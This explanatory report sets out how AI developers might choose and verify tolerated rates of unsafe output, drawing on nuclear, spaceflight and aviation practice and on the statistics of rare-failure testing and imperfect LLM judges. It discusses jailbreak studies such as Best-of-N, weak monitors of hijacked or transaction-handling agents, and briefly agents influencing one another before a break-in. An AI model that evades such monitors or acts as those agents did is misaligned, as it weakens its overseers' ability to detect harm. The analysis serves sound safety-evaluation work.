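*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the upper limit is about 1 in 88 million per hour.

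NASA accepts much higher risks. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required the probability of death or permanent disability for anyone on board to be no more than 1 in 270 per mission. According to SpaceNews, this covers a 210-day stay at the International Space Station, including launch and re-entry, and the equivalent value at the end of the space shuttle programme was 1 in 90. The shuttle's actual record was worse, at 1 in 70, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), which also gives a threshold of about 1 in 30 for each of the first two Artemis moon landings, from launch to splashdown.

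The 1 in 270 figure comes from a model and changes with the model's inputs. *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a 2018 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that different NASA officials were using thresholds of 1 in 150, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270. Some used an older model of orbital debris, and others used a newer one that made every threshold harder to meet. Only one of the assessments counted precautions such as inspecting the spacecraft for damage in orbit. Boeing could have met the 1 in 270 requirement under one set of assumptions and missed the looser 1 in 150 under another. GAO records that NASA later documented that both companies had met the contract requirement, but NASA's safety advisory panel had cautioned against treating the number as an absolute measure of risk in flight. Both companies did change their designs, adding debris shielding to improve their scores.

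### Human pilots and drivers

Informal estimates of human failure rates are even lower. Americans have roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. Airlines flew about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic, with a handful of fatal crashes. If each flight gives the pilots 100 chances to crash, they crash about once in a billion chances.

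The 100 decisions per mile and 100 chances per flight are guesses, and the results shift in proportion to them. These estimates count only deaths. Drivers make many bad decisions that kill nobody, so the figure corresponds to the failure rate times the chance of harm, $pq$. In the invented example, $pq$ is about one in 91 million per dangerous request and one in 910 billion per message. The rate per request is higher than the drivers' one in 10 billion and the rate per message is lower, so whether an AI system is "safer than a human" depends heavily on what counts as a decision.

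### What AI developers' frameworks state

Sixteen AI developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Most of the thresholds they have since published describe what a model can do. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the three largest developers' approaches to cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Neither threshold includes a probability. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its framework in February 2026, though it still tests for these abilities.

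Some documents put numbers on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. But a risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework gave no probability for any specific risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that vague wording, such as "meaningful uplift" in thresholds for biological weapons, also makes enforcement harder.

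One reason for this is that developers can test a model's abilities before release, but cannot observe how many people will misuse it or how many will succeed. The data are also poor. For their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their other inputs as illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to propose any numerical threshold. Companies also have a reason not to publish estimates, since almost any figure would look bad.

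Many developers instead judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. This avoids estimating total risk. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when the baseline keeps changing. If each of ten successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, the last would be about six times as risky as the original baseline.

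A capability threshold determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how often those safeguards may fail, which a tolerated rate is meant to specify. Two companies whose models cross the same threshold could both add safeguards, but one company's might fail 1 in 1,000 times and the other's 1 in a billion.

### Whether engineering tolerances carry over

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI developers should adopt the habits of mature industries. Well-run oil and gas companies accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a single death from one source. They require the odds to be much lower for an accident that could poison a nearby city, and they don't start an operation if they can't show it is safe enough. During the Second World War, the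 physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

That is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit, but the comparison is loose. The survey covered the whole field rather than one project in one year, a difference the essay acknowledges, and Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics. Neither difference undermines the essay's main argument that the tolerated rate should be lower when harm is wider and less reversible. The essay also asks developers to publish the risk they believe remains after their safeguards, and its author knew of none that had done so.

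The opposing argument is that these industries can meet their tolerances only because of conditions that AI lacks. Engineers can specify exactly what a safety system must do. In one IEC example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Nobody could write an equally complete specification for an agent asked to run a business, since its value lies in handling situations its designers did not foresee. Specification mistakes are common even for simple equipment. IEC cites a study that traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents to the specification.

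AI systems also operate under less stable conditions. An aircraft manufacturer certifies a fixed design for a defined range of weather and use, whereas AI developers update their models often and users keep finding new uses for them. Zhao points out that a change in the software or its environment can invalidate earlier evidence about reliability. AI failures tend not to be independent. Two pumps from the same factory may wear out at different times, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, and copies can influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

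The draft third edition of IEC 61508, described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into three classes. It covers class I software and, with extra requirements, class II. For class III, engineers can apply safety integrity levels (SILs) only to the hardware that runs the software. A large language model would presumably fall into class III, so its developer could not use the standard to claim a SIL for the model.

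Aviation practice weakens both positions. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and says that they aren't targets for the accident rate. For complex software, it relies heavily on controlling and checking the development process. Aviation's use of $10^{-9}$ therefore doesn't justify demanding the same rate from a language model. But aviation sets strict safety requirements for software even without a dependable failure rate, so the lack of one is a poor reason for AI developers to have no such requirements. AI developers could also adopt aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Following it doesn't require an accurate failure rate.

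Copying the number would also require choosing a unit. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, $10^{-9}$ per message would allow about 900 unsafe outputs a year. The same rate per hour of service would allow one every 114,000 years. A developer has to derive its own rate from the harm it is trying to prevent.

The objection about specifications is strongest for general-purpose agents and weaker for narrow prohibitions. "Never give working instructions for making a nerve agent" is much closer to IEC's valve than "run this company well". Experts may still disagree about borderline answers, but for prohibitions like this, a developer can at least define a failure, estimate how often people ask, and state a tolerated rate and the assumptions behind it.

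## What a test with few or no failures shows

After choosing a tolerated failure rate, a developer has to check whether the system meets it. The simplest way is naive sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws $n$ requests from the input distribution, samples one answer to each and counts the unsafe ones. If $x$ answers are unsafe, the estimated failure rate is $x/n$. Over many repetitions, these estimates average out to the true rate. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it needs many samples.

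### The cost of counting

Score each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average score is the failure rate $p$. With probability $p$ a score lies $1-p$ above that average, and with probability $1-p$ it lies $p$ below, so its variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

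$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When failures are rare, $1-p$ is almost 1, so the standard error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however many answers the tester reads. At a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, that means $10^7$ samples, the figure that Kim and colleagues also give before they turn to a learned sampling method that takes less compute. A test of 100,000 answers at that rate would produce one failure on average and none at all 37% of the time.

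Measuring a model's failure rate therefore takes ten times as much testing each time the rate falls tenfold. Methods that need less testing can introduce errors. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that two such methods for estimating how often an AI agent completes a task gave biased results.

### When nothing fails

If no answer is unsafe, the estimated rate is zero, and putting zero into the formula gives a standard error of zero. That would mean a clean test of ten answers had proved the model perfect. A better approach is to work out which failure rates would make a clean test surprising. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

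$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ tests with no failures. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of sets of $n$ tests would include at least one failure.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is $3 \times 10^{-4}$. On a service with 2.5 billion uses a day, a failure rate that high would produce 750,000 unsafe outputs daily. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The table shows how many tests are needed for a smaller upper bound.

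| Target rate | Clean tests needed to show it (95%) | Tests needed to estimate it with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 10 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 100 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| $10^{-12}$ | 3 trillion | 100 trillion |

A developer needs fewer tests if it tests only requests on the dangerous subject. In the invented example of one harmful event a year, the tolerated rate was about 1 in 910 million over all messages and 1 in 91,000 over requests on the dangerous subject. Showing that a model meets the first rate takes about 2.7 billion tests without a failure, while the second takes about 270,000. The smaller test is enough only if the model never fails on other subjects and the developer knows what share of traffic is on the dangerous subject.

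A model that just meets the target will probably fail a test sized to confirm that target with no failures. Suppose the target is $10^{-5}$, the test has 300,000 requests and the model's true rate is a third of the target. The expected number of failures is one, so the model has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its true rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the target. A developer who expects a few failures can plan a longer test that allows some. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ requests is about $3/n$ with no failures, $4.7/n$ with one and $6.3/n$ with two.

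### Exact intervals

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives a range of rates with a lower and an upper end. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, the upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have probability $\alpha/2$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, p_U^{\,k}\,(1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more failures would have probability $\alpha/2$. One failure in 10,000 tests gives a 95% interval from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$, a 220-fold range. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a lower end below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

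With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = \alpha/2$. Some of the models that Kim and colleagues tested on arithmetic made no errors in a million trials, and the paper gives them 99% intervals from 0 to $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Setting $\alpha/2$ to 0.005 and $n$ to a million gives the same upper limit. The rule of three gives $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because it uses 95% confidence and puts all the remaining 5% on one side.

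The interval is calculated correctly, but it is too narrow to describe new answers because the million trials drew on stored ones. To save computing time, Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 answers to each of about 100,000 problems and sampled repeatedly from them. If each problem counted as only one independent trial, the upper end of the interval would be ten times higher.

The decision whether to accept a model should rest on the upper bound, not the estimate. Zhao describes a hypothetical customer-service model that is allowed serious failures in at most 2.5% of conversations. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the model. It also doesn't prove that the model exceeds the limit.

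### Rates that testing struggles to reach

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer whose probability of failing in a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, one test computer would take 1.1 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 computers tested at once would take 114 years to produce a single failure.

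Butler and Finelli then tried two ways around this. The first was to extrapolate from debugging. They fitted a trend to one program's failure rates as programmers removed its first six bugs, then extended it. The trend reached the target rate once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The second was redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But confirming that they fail independently would take another impossibly long test. For example, if each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were 1,000 times higher, a 100-year test would most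 likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than American traffic, which has 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

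The 400-year estimate assumes a fleet of a hundred cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But Waymo was already carrying passengers during those miles, and the question in 2016 was whether anyone could show the cars were safe beforehand. The first calculation also assumes no deaths, which Waymo's figures don't establish. The figures are much stronger evidence about serious injuries, which are more common than deaths and so take fewer miles to measure. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death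 than human drivers do.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the large numbers and finds that fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already rare, needs 1.9 billion. By itself, a record of three million miles without a death rules out only rates above about 100 deaths per 100 million miles, some 90 times the American average. Young's lower figures must therefore be based on a different criterion, or on information beyond the fleet's own record of deaths.

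A language model is easier to test than a car or a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than people use them. For a program that runs once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculated that showing the same $10^{-9}$ would take 16 days. A developer can likewise run thousands of copies of a model at once. At 1,000 answers a second, 3 billion tests take 35 days, and at a tenth of a cent to generate and grade each answer, they would cost $3 million. The speed and price are invented, but they suggest that a rate of $10^{-9}$ per short answer is possible to show but expensive.

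The old conclusion still holds for stricter targets and slower tasks. At the same speed, showing a rate of $10^{-12}$ would take 95 years. If each test is an hour-long agent task, 3 billion tests would take about 340,000 years of running time, or more than three years with 100,000 copies running in parallel.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that computing power has moved the limits of testing, since fast computers can now simulate very long tests of some software. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the judge catches every failure. Three billion answers are weak evidence about a rate of $10^{-9}$ if the judge misses one unsafe answer in ten thousand and all the remaining unsafe answers are of the kind it misses.

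### What prior belief adds

A 95% confidence bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate lies below it. To calculate that probability, the tester has to start with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the result using Bayes' theorem.

One simple prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the true rate exceeds $r$ is then $(1-r)^{n+1}$, so the 95% bound is practically the same as the rule of three. The same prior gives the chance that the next $m$ uses will all be safe:

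$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 10,000 uses will also be clean is about even. The chance that a whole day of 2.5 billion uses will pass without a failure is about 1 in 250,000. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for hours of operation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Without prior knowledge, an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion hours without failure.

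That prior is a strange way to describe ignorance, though, because it gives a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time and only a one-in-a-billion chance that its failure rate is below $10^{-9}$. Most developers know more than that about their model, and a short test may then change their minds very little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that training has completely removed a flaw, and that otherwise the flaw causes one failure in 100,000 uses. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the flaw remains falls from 50% to 47.5%. After 300,000, it falls to 4.7%, which is still higher than the starting probability of a developer who put it at 1% before testing.

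Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an engineer has tested a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one solution, the engineer had to believe before the test that the chance was 45.8%. Other priors giving the same conclusion required an initial belief even closer to 50%. A short test can therefore support a very strong claim only for someone who almost believed it beforehand.

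A record of success with earlier products made in the same way might justify such a belief. If $k$ earlier products all met the target, and the tester started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. After ten successes, the next product would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. AI developers have released few comparable models, and no developer has shown that an earlier model met a target such as $10^{-9}$.

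Evidence about how engineers built a system can also support the belief that a particular fault is absent. Littlewood and Strigini distinguished this in 2011 from the belief that the fault is rare. The argument for absence can be strong for a short program with a precise specification, but it is much weaker for a language model, which usually gives some small probability to almost any text.

### What breaks the formulas

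These calculations all assume that the tests are independent. Some requests can be riskier than others, as long as each test draws a new request and samples a single answer.

Tests are not independent when testers build many of them from a few requests. Suppose 10,000 clean tests consist of 100 requests with 100 answers each. If the model either always or never fails on a given request, the set is equivalent to only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same request, the set is equivalent to $10{,}000/(1 + 99 \times 0.1)$, or about 920, independent tests, and the bound is about 0.3%. Rewordings of one request and successive turns of one conversation cause the same problem.

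If a developer reuses a test after fixing the model, the result can be clean even when the model has hardly improved. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, with the failures spread thinly over a vast number of possible requests. A test of 10,000 requests finds about ten failures. The developer trains the model on only those ten, runs the same test again and finds none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, while the true rate is still almost 1 in 1,000. A fresh sample of 10,000 would show about ten new failures.

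Even when fixes work, each one tends to improve reliability less than the last, because testers find the most common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao points out that removing 100 such faults improves reliability a tenth as much as removing one that shows up every five years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to rule that out is another long run without failures.

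Choosing among versions has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the test. A model with a true failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests with no failures. If a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. If the developer releases that version, the upper bound claimed for its failure rate will be about the same as its actual rate.

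Stopping a test when the result looks good also invalidates the calculation. In the crudest form, a tester restarts the count after each failure and stops at 10,000 clean answers in a row. A model with a failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ will reach that run after about 64,000 tests on average, by which time the tester will have discarded about 19 failures.

A subtler form counts every failure. The tester stops after 10,000 tests if there are no failures. If there is exactly one, the tester runs another 5,800 and accepts the model if there are no more. Zero failures in 10,000 tests and one in 15,800 both give a 95% upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, so either result looks sound. But a model whose true failure rate is exactly $3 \times 10^{-4}$ has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a 2.6% chance of passing at the second, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is 7.6%, not 5%. A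 third chance on the same terms would raise it to about 9.4%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of tests in advance or by using a sequential method, which sets a stricter standard at each look to keep the total at 5%.

Model updates also limit how long a result stays valid. A developer who spent 35 days running 3 billion tests might replace the model a few weeks later.

After an update, ignoring the old version's tests would waste what the developer has learned, but counting them fully assumes that the update did no harm. Suppose the old version passed a million tests without a failure and the new one has passed 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ if the old tests count fully and $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher, if they don't count at all. How much they should count depends on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and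 Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

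## When the judge of unsafe outputs makes mistakes

Counting failures also requires a judge that can recognise them. Reading a million answers by hand is too expensive for most testers, so they usually have another language model do it, with a prompt that defines what counts as unsafe. OpenAI measures failure rates for ChatGPT this way, using graders that Williams and colleagues describe as validated but possibly imperfect. Zhao warns that a judge's errors "can create false precision", because a large test gives a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

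Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity $r$ is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate $f$ is the share of safe outputs that it flags.

### Why a good judge fails on rare failures

The table shows what a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag in a million outputs from models with different true failure rates.

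| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Flagged rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |

In the last row, the million outputs contain only 10 failures. The judge finds nine of them but also flags about 1,000 safe outputs, so the measured failure rate is about a hundred times the true rate. The judge is no worse than in the first row, but there are far more safe outputs for each failure. This is the base-rate problem, and it also affects classifiers that block outputs.

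Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Missed violations can lower the estimate only by the share missed, but false positives can multiply it many times over, so they write their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

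*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector would rank a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alerts for every real one. At 0.1%, only 1 alert in 250 would be real. The result also depended on the harmless runs. With attacks at 2% of runs, 11.7% of alerts were right if all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. A judge's false positive rate on one kind of traffic may therefore not carry over to another.

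### Correcting the count

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true failure rate $p$ follows from the flagged rate $m$. Flags come from unsafe outputs that the judge catches and safe outputs that it gets wrong:

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

This correction is usually credited to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, $m$ is 0.00100899, and the formula returns (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is exactly 1 in 100,000.

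The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in $f$ can greatly distort the result. If the tester's figure for $f$ is off by 10%, the numerator changes by 0.0001, which is ten times the failure rate being estimated. A tester who believes $f$ is 0.0009 will calculate a rate 12 times too high, and one who believes it is 0.0011 will get a negative rate.

If people check $n$ safe outputs to estimate $f$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. Reducing it to one-millionth, a tenth of the true failure rate, would take a billion checked outputs. Without a judge, people could measure the failure rate with the same precision by reading 10 million outputs and counting the failures.

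*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a general condition for when correcting a judge's errors gives a better estimate than using the same human labels to count failures directly. For rare failures and a judge that catches 90% of them, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 0.7 times the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 1 safe output in 140,000.

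### How the correction performs

The correction works well for common behaviours. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95% interval from the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they tested there met the condition for doing better than human labels alone.

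Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Their main simulation combined 100 human labels with 10,000 judge labels and set the limit at 25%. Because the test allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, it certified good models less often than a test given the exact rates. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a hundred randomly chosen answers would almost certainly include no failures, so the tester could not use them to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The example judge would also have a 90% chance of making no mistakes on them, in which case the tester would estimate $f$ as zero and make no correction.

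Real calibration sets are often about this small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers after checking the judge on 164 pairs. The judge labeled 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%.

Testers can deliberately collect more failures to calibrate on. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the labelled set and the test have different shares of failures, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those error rates can differ greatly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) used a judge that called 0.63% of one small model's answers unsafe. To check the judge, one of them graded 200 answers from that model and another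 model without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 76% of the failures, but their counts imply that it also flagged 17 of the 104 safe answers, or 16%. They did not apply the correction, which with these figures would put the model's failure rate at −26%. A judge that flags 0.63% of all answers can't be wrongly flagging 16% of the safe ones, so the 200 must have been much harder to judge than the rest.

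Reusing one calibration for several models is risky for the same reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference $r - f$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Sharing a calibration in that study could produce a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends checking $r - f$ separately for each model. At low failure rates, even a high $r - f$ is not enough. The example judge's is 0.899, but if its false positive rate were 0.0010 on one model's answers and 0.0012 on another's, using the first figure for both would put the second model's failure rate at 23 times its true value.

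### Reviewing what the judge flags

The most useful remedy is to have people review every output the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,009 outputs instead of a million and find the nine failures among them. Finding 100 failures, enough for a relative error of 10%, would take about 11 million judged outputs and 11,200 human readings. If the reviewers are accurate, they don't need to know the judge's false positive rate.

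*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much judging errors can change a result. The study attacked four open models with several jailbreak methods and used StrongREJECT, a common scorer for answers to harmful requests, to flag the successes. People then read 6,642 flagged answers and found only 1,437, about 22%, harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, draws up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one that looks most harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest once the study allowed for false flags. Drawing more answers gives the judge more chances to flag a safe one by mistake. A judge with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers.

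Angell and colleagues also used StrongREJECT to score their 10,000 samples per request, so false flags may have inflated their figures too. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one flagged answer to 17.9% of requests. Even if all those flags were false, the judge's false positive rate on that model's answers would be only about 1 in 50,000, assuming the rate was the same for every request. At that rate, false flags could not account for the much higher share of requests that drew a flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge may err more often on Llama's answers.

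Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, they would add 50 false failures to the nine real ones. A second reviewer would catch careless errors, but not the cases where both reviewers judge the same safe answer to be unsafe.

Adding more judges has the same weakness. If two judges with the example's error rates made their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag an output would leave about eight real failures and one false alarm per million outputs. If they shared a tenth of their false positives, there would be about 100 false alarms per million instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% on answers that all the others misjudged.

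A stricter threshold on the judge's score also reduces false alarms, but it makes the judge miss more failures. It helps only if the score separates safe from unsafe answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have worked. These judges probably do better on ordinary traffic, because the study included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals.

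### Failures that nobody flags

None of these remedies finds the tenth failure in the example, which the judge missed. It is one of 998,991 unflagged outputs, and a random audit of 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of including it. If the audit finds nothing, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged outputs are unsafe, a limit 30 times the total failure rate. Showing that missed failures are no more common than flagged ones would require reading about 330,000 unflagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not label unflagged answers, calling this "prohibitively inefficient", so its 22% does not measure how many failures the scorer missed.

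Audits are still worth doing because they can reveal that a judge misses many unsafe outputs. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs were unsafe, reading 3,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe output.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge, which monitored agents that handle transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. The correction can't help, because the formula gives zero or a negative number when the judge flags nothing. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a report without independent human labels.

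If a tester knew that the judge's sensitivity was 0.2, finding no flags in 10,000 outputs would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(0.2 × 10,000), or 0.15%, five times the usual bound. But testers can measure sensitivity only on failures found by other means, such as red-teaming, and the judge may be worst at catching the kinds of failure that red-teamers didn't think of.

### The cut-off defines the rate

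Even a judge that never made a mistake by its own standard would need a cut-off. The StrongREJECT scorer that Angell and colleagues used is a small language model prompted to pretend to be a malicious user and grade how useful an answer is from 1 to 5. These grades are converted to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The lowest grade is for refusals and useless answers, the highest is for the fullest possible help, and the three in between are for partial help. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more, which includes the highest grade of partial help but not the two below it.

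One answer to a request for help making a fake passport scored exactly 0.75. It warned that this was illegal and then listed "the general steps" for educational purposes. With a cut-off of 1, it would count as safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million answers include 10 that score 1, 40 that score 0.75 and 150 that score 0.5 or 0.25. The failure rate is then 10 per million with a cut-off of 1, 50 per million with a cut-off of 0.75 and 200 per million with a cut-off of 0.25.

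StrongREJECT also has a version that grades refusal, convincingness and specificity separately and combines them:

$$S = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{convincingness} + \text{specificity} - 2}{8}$$

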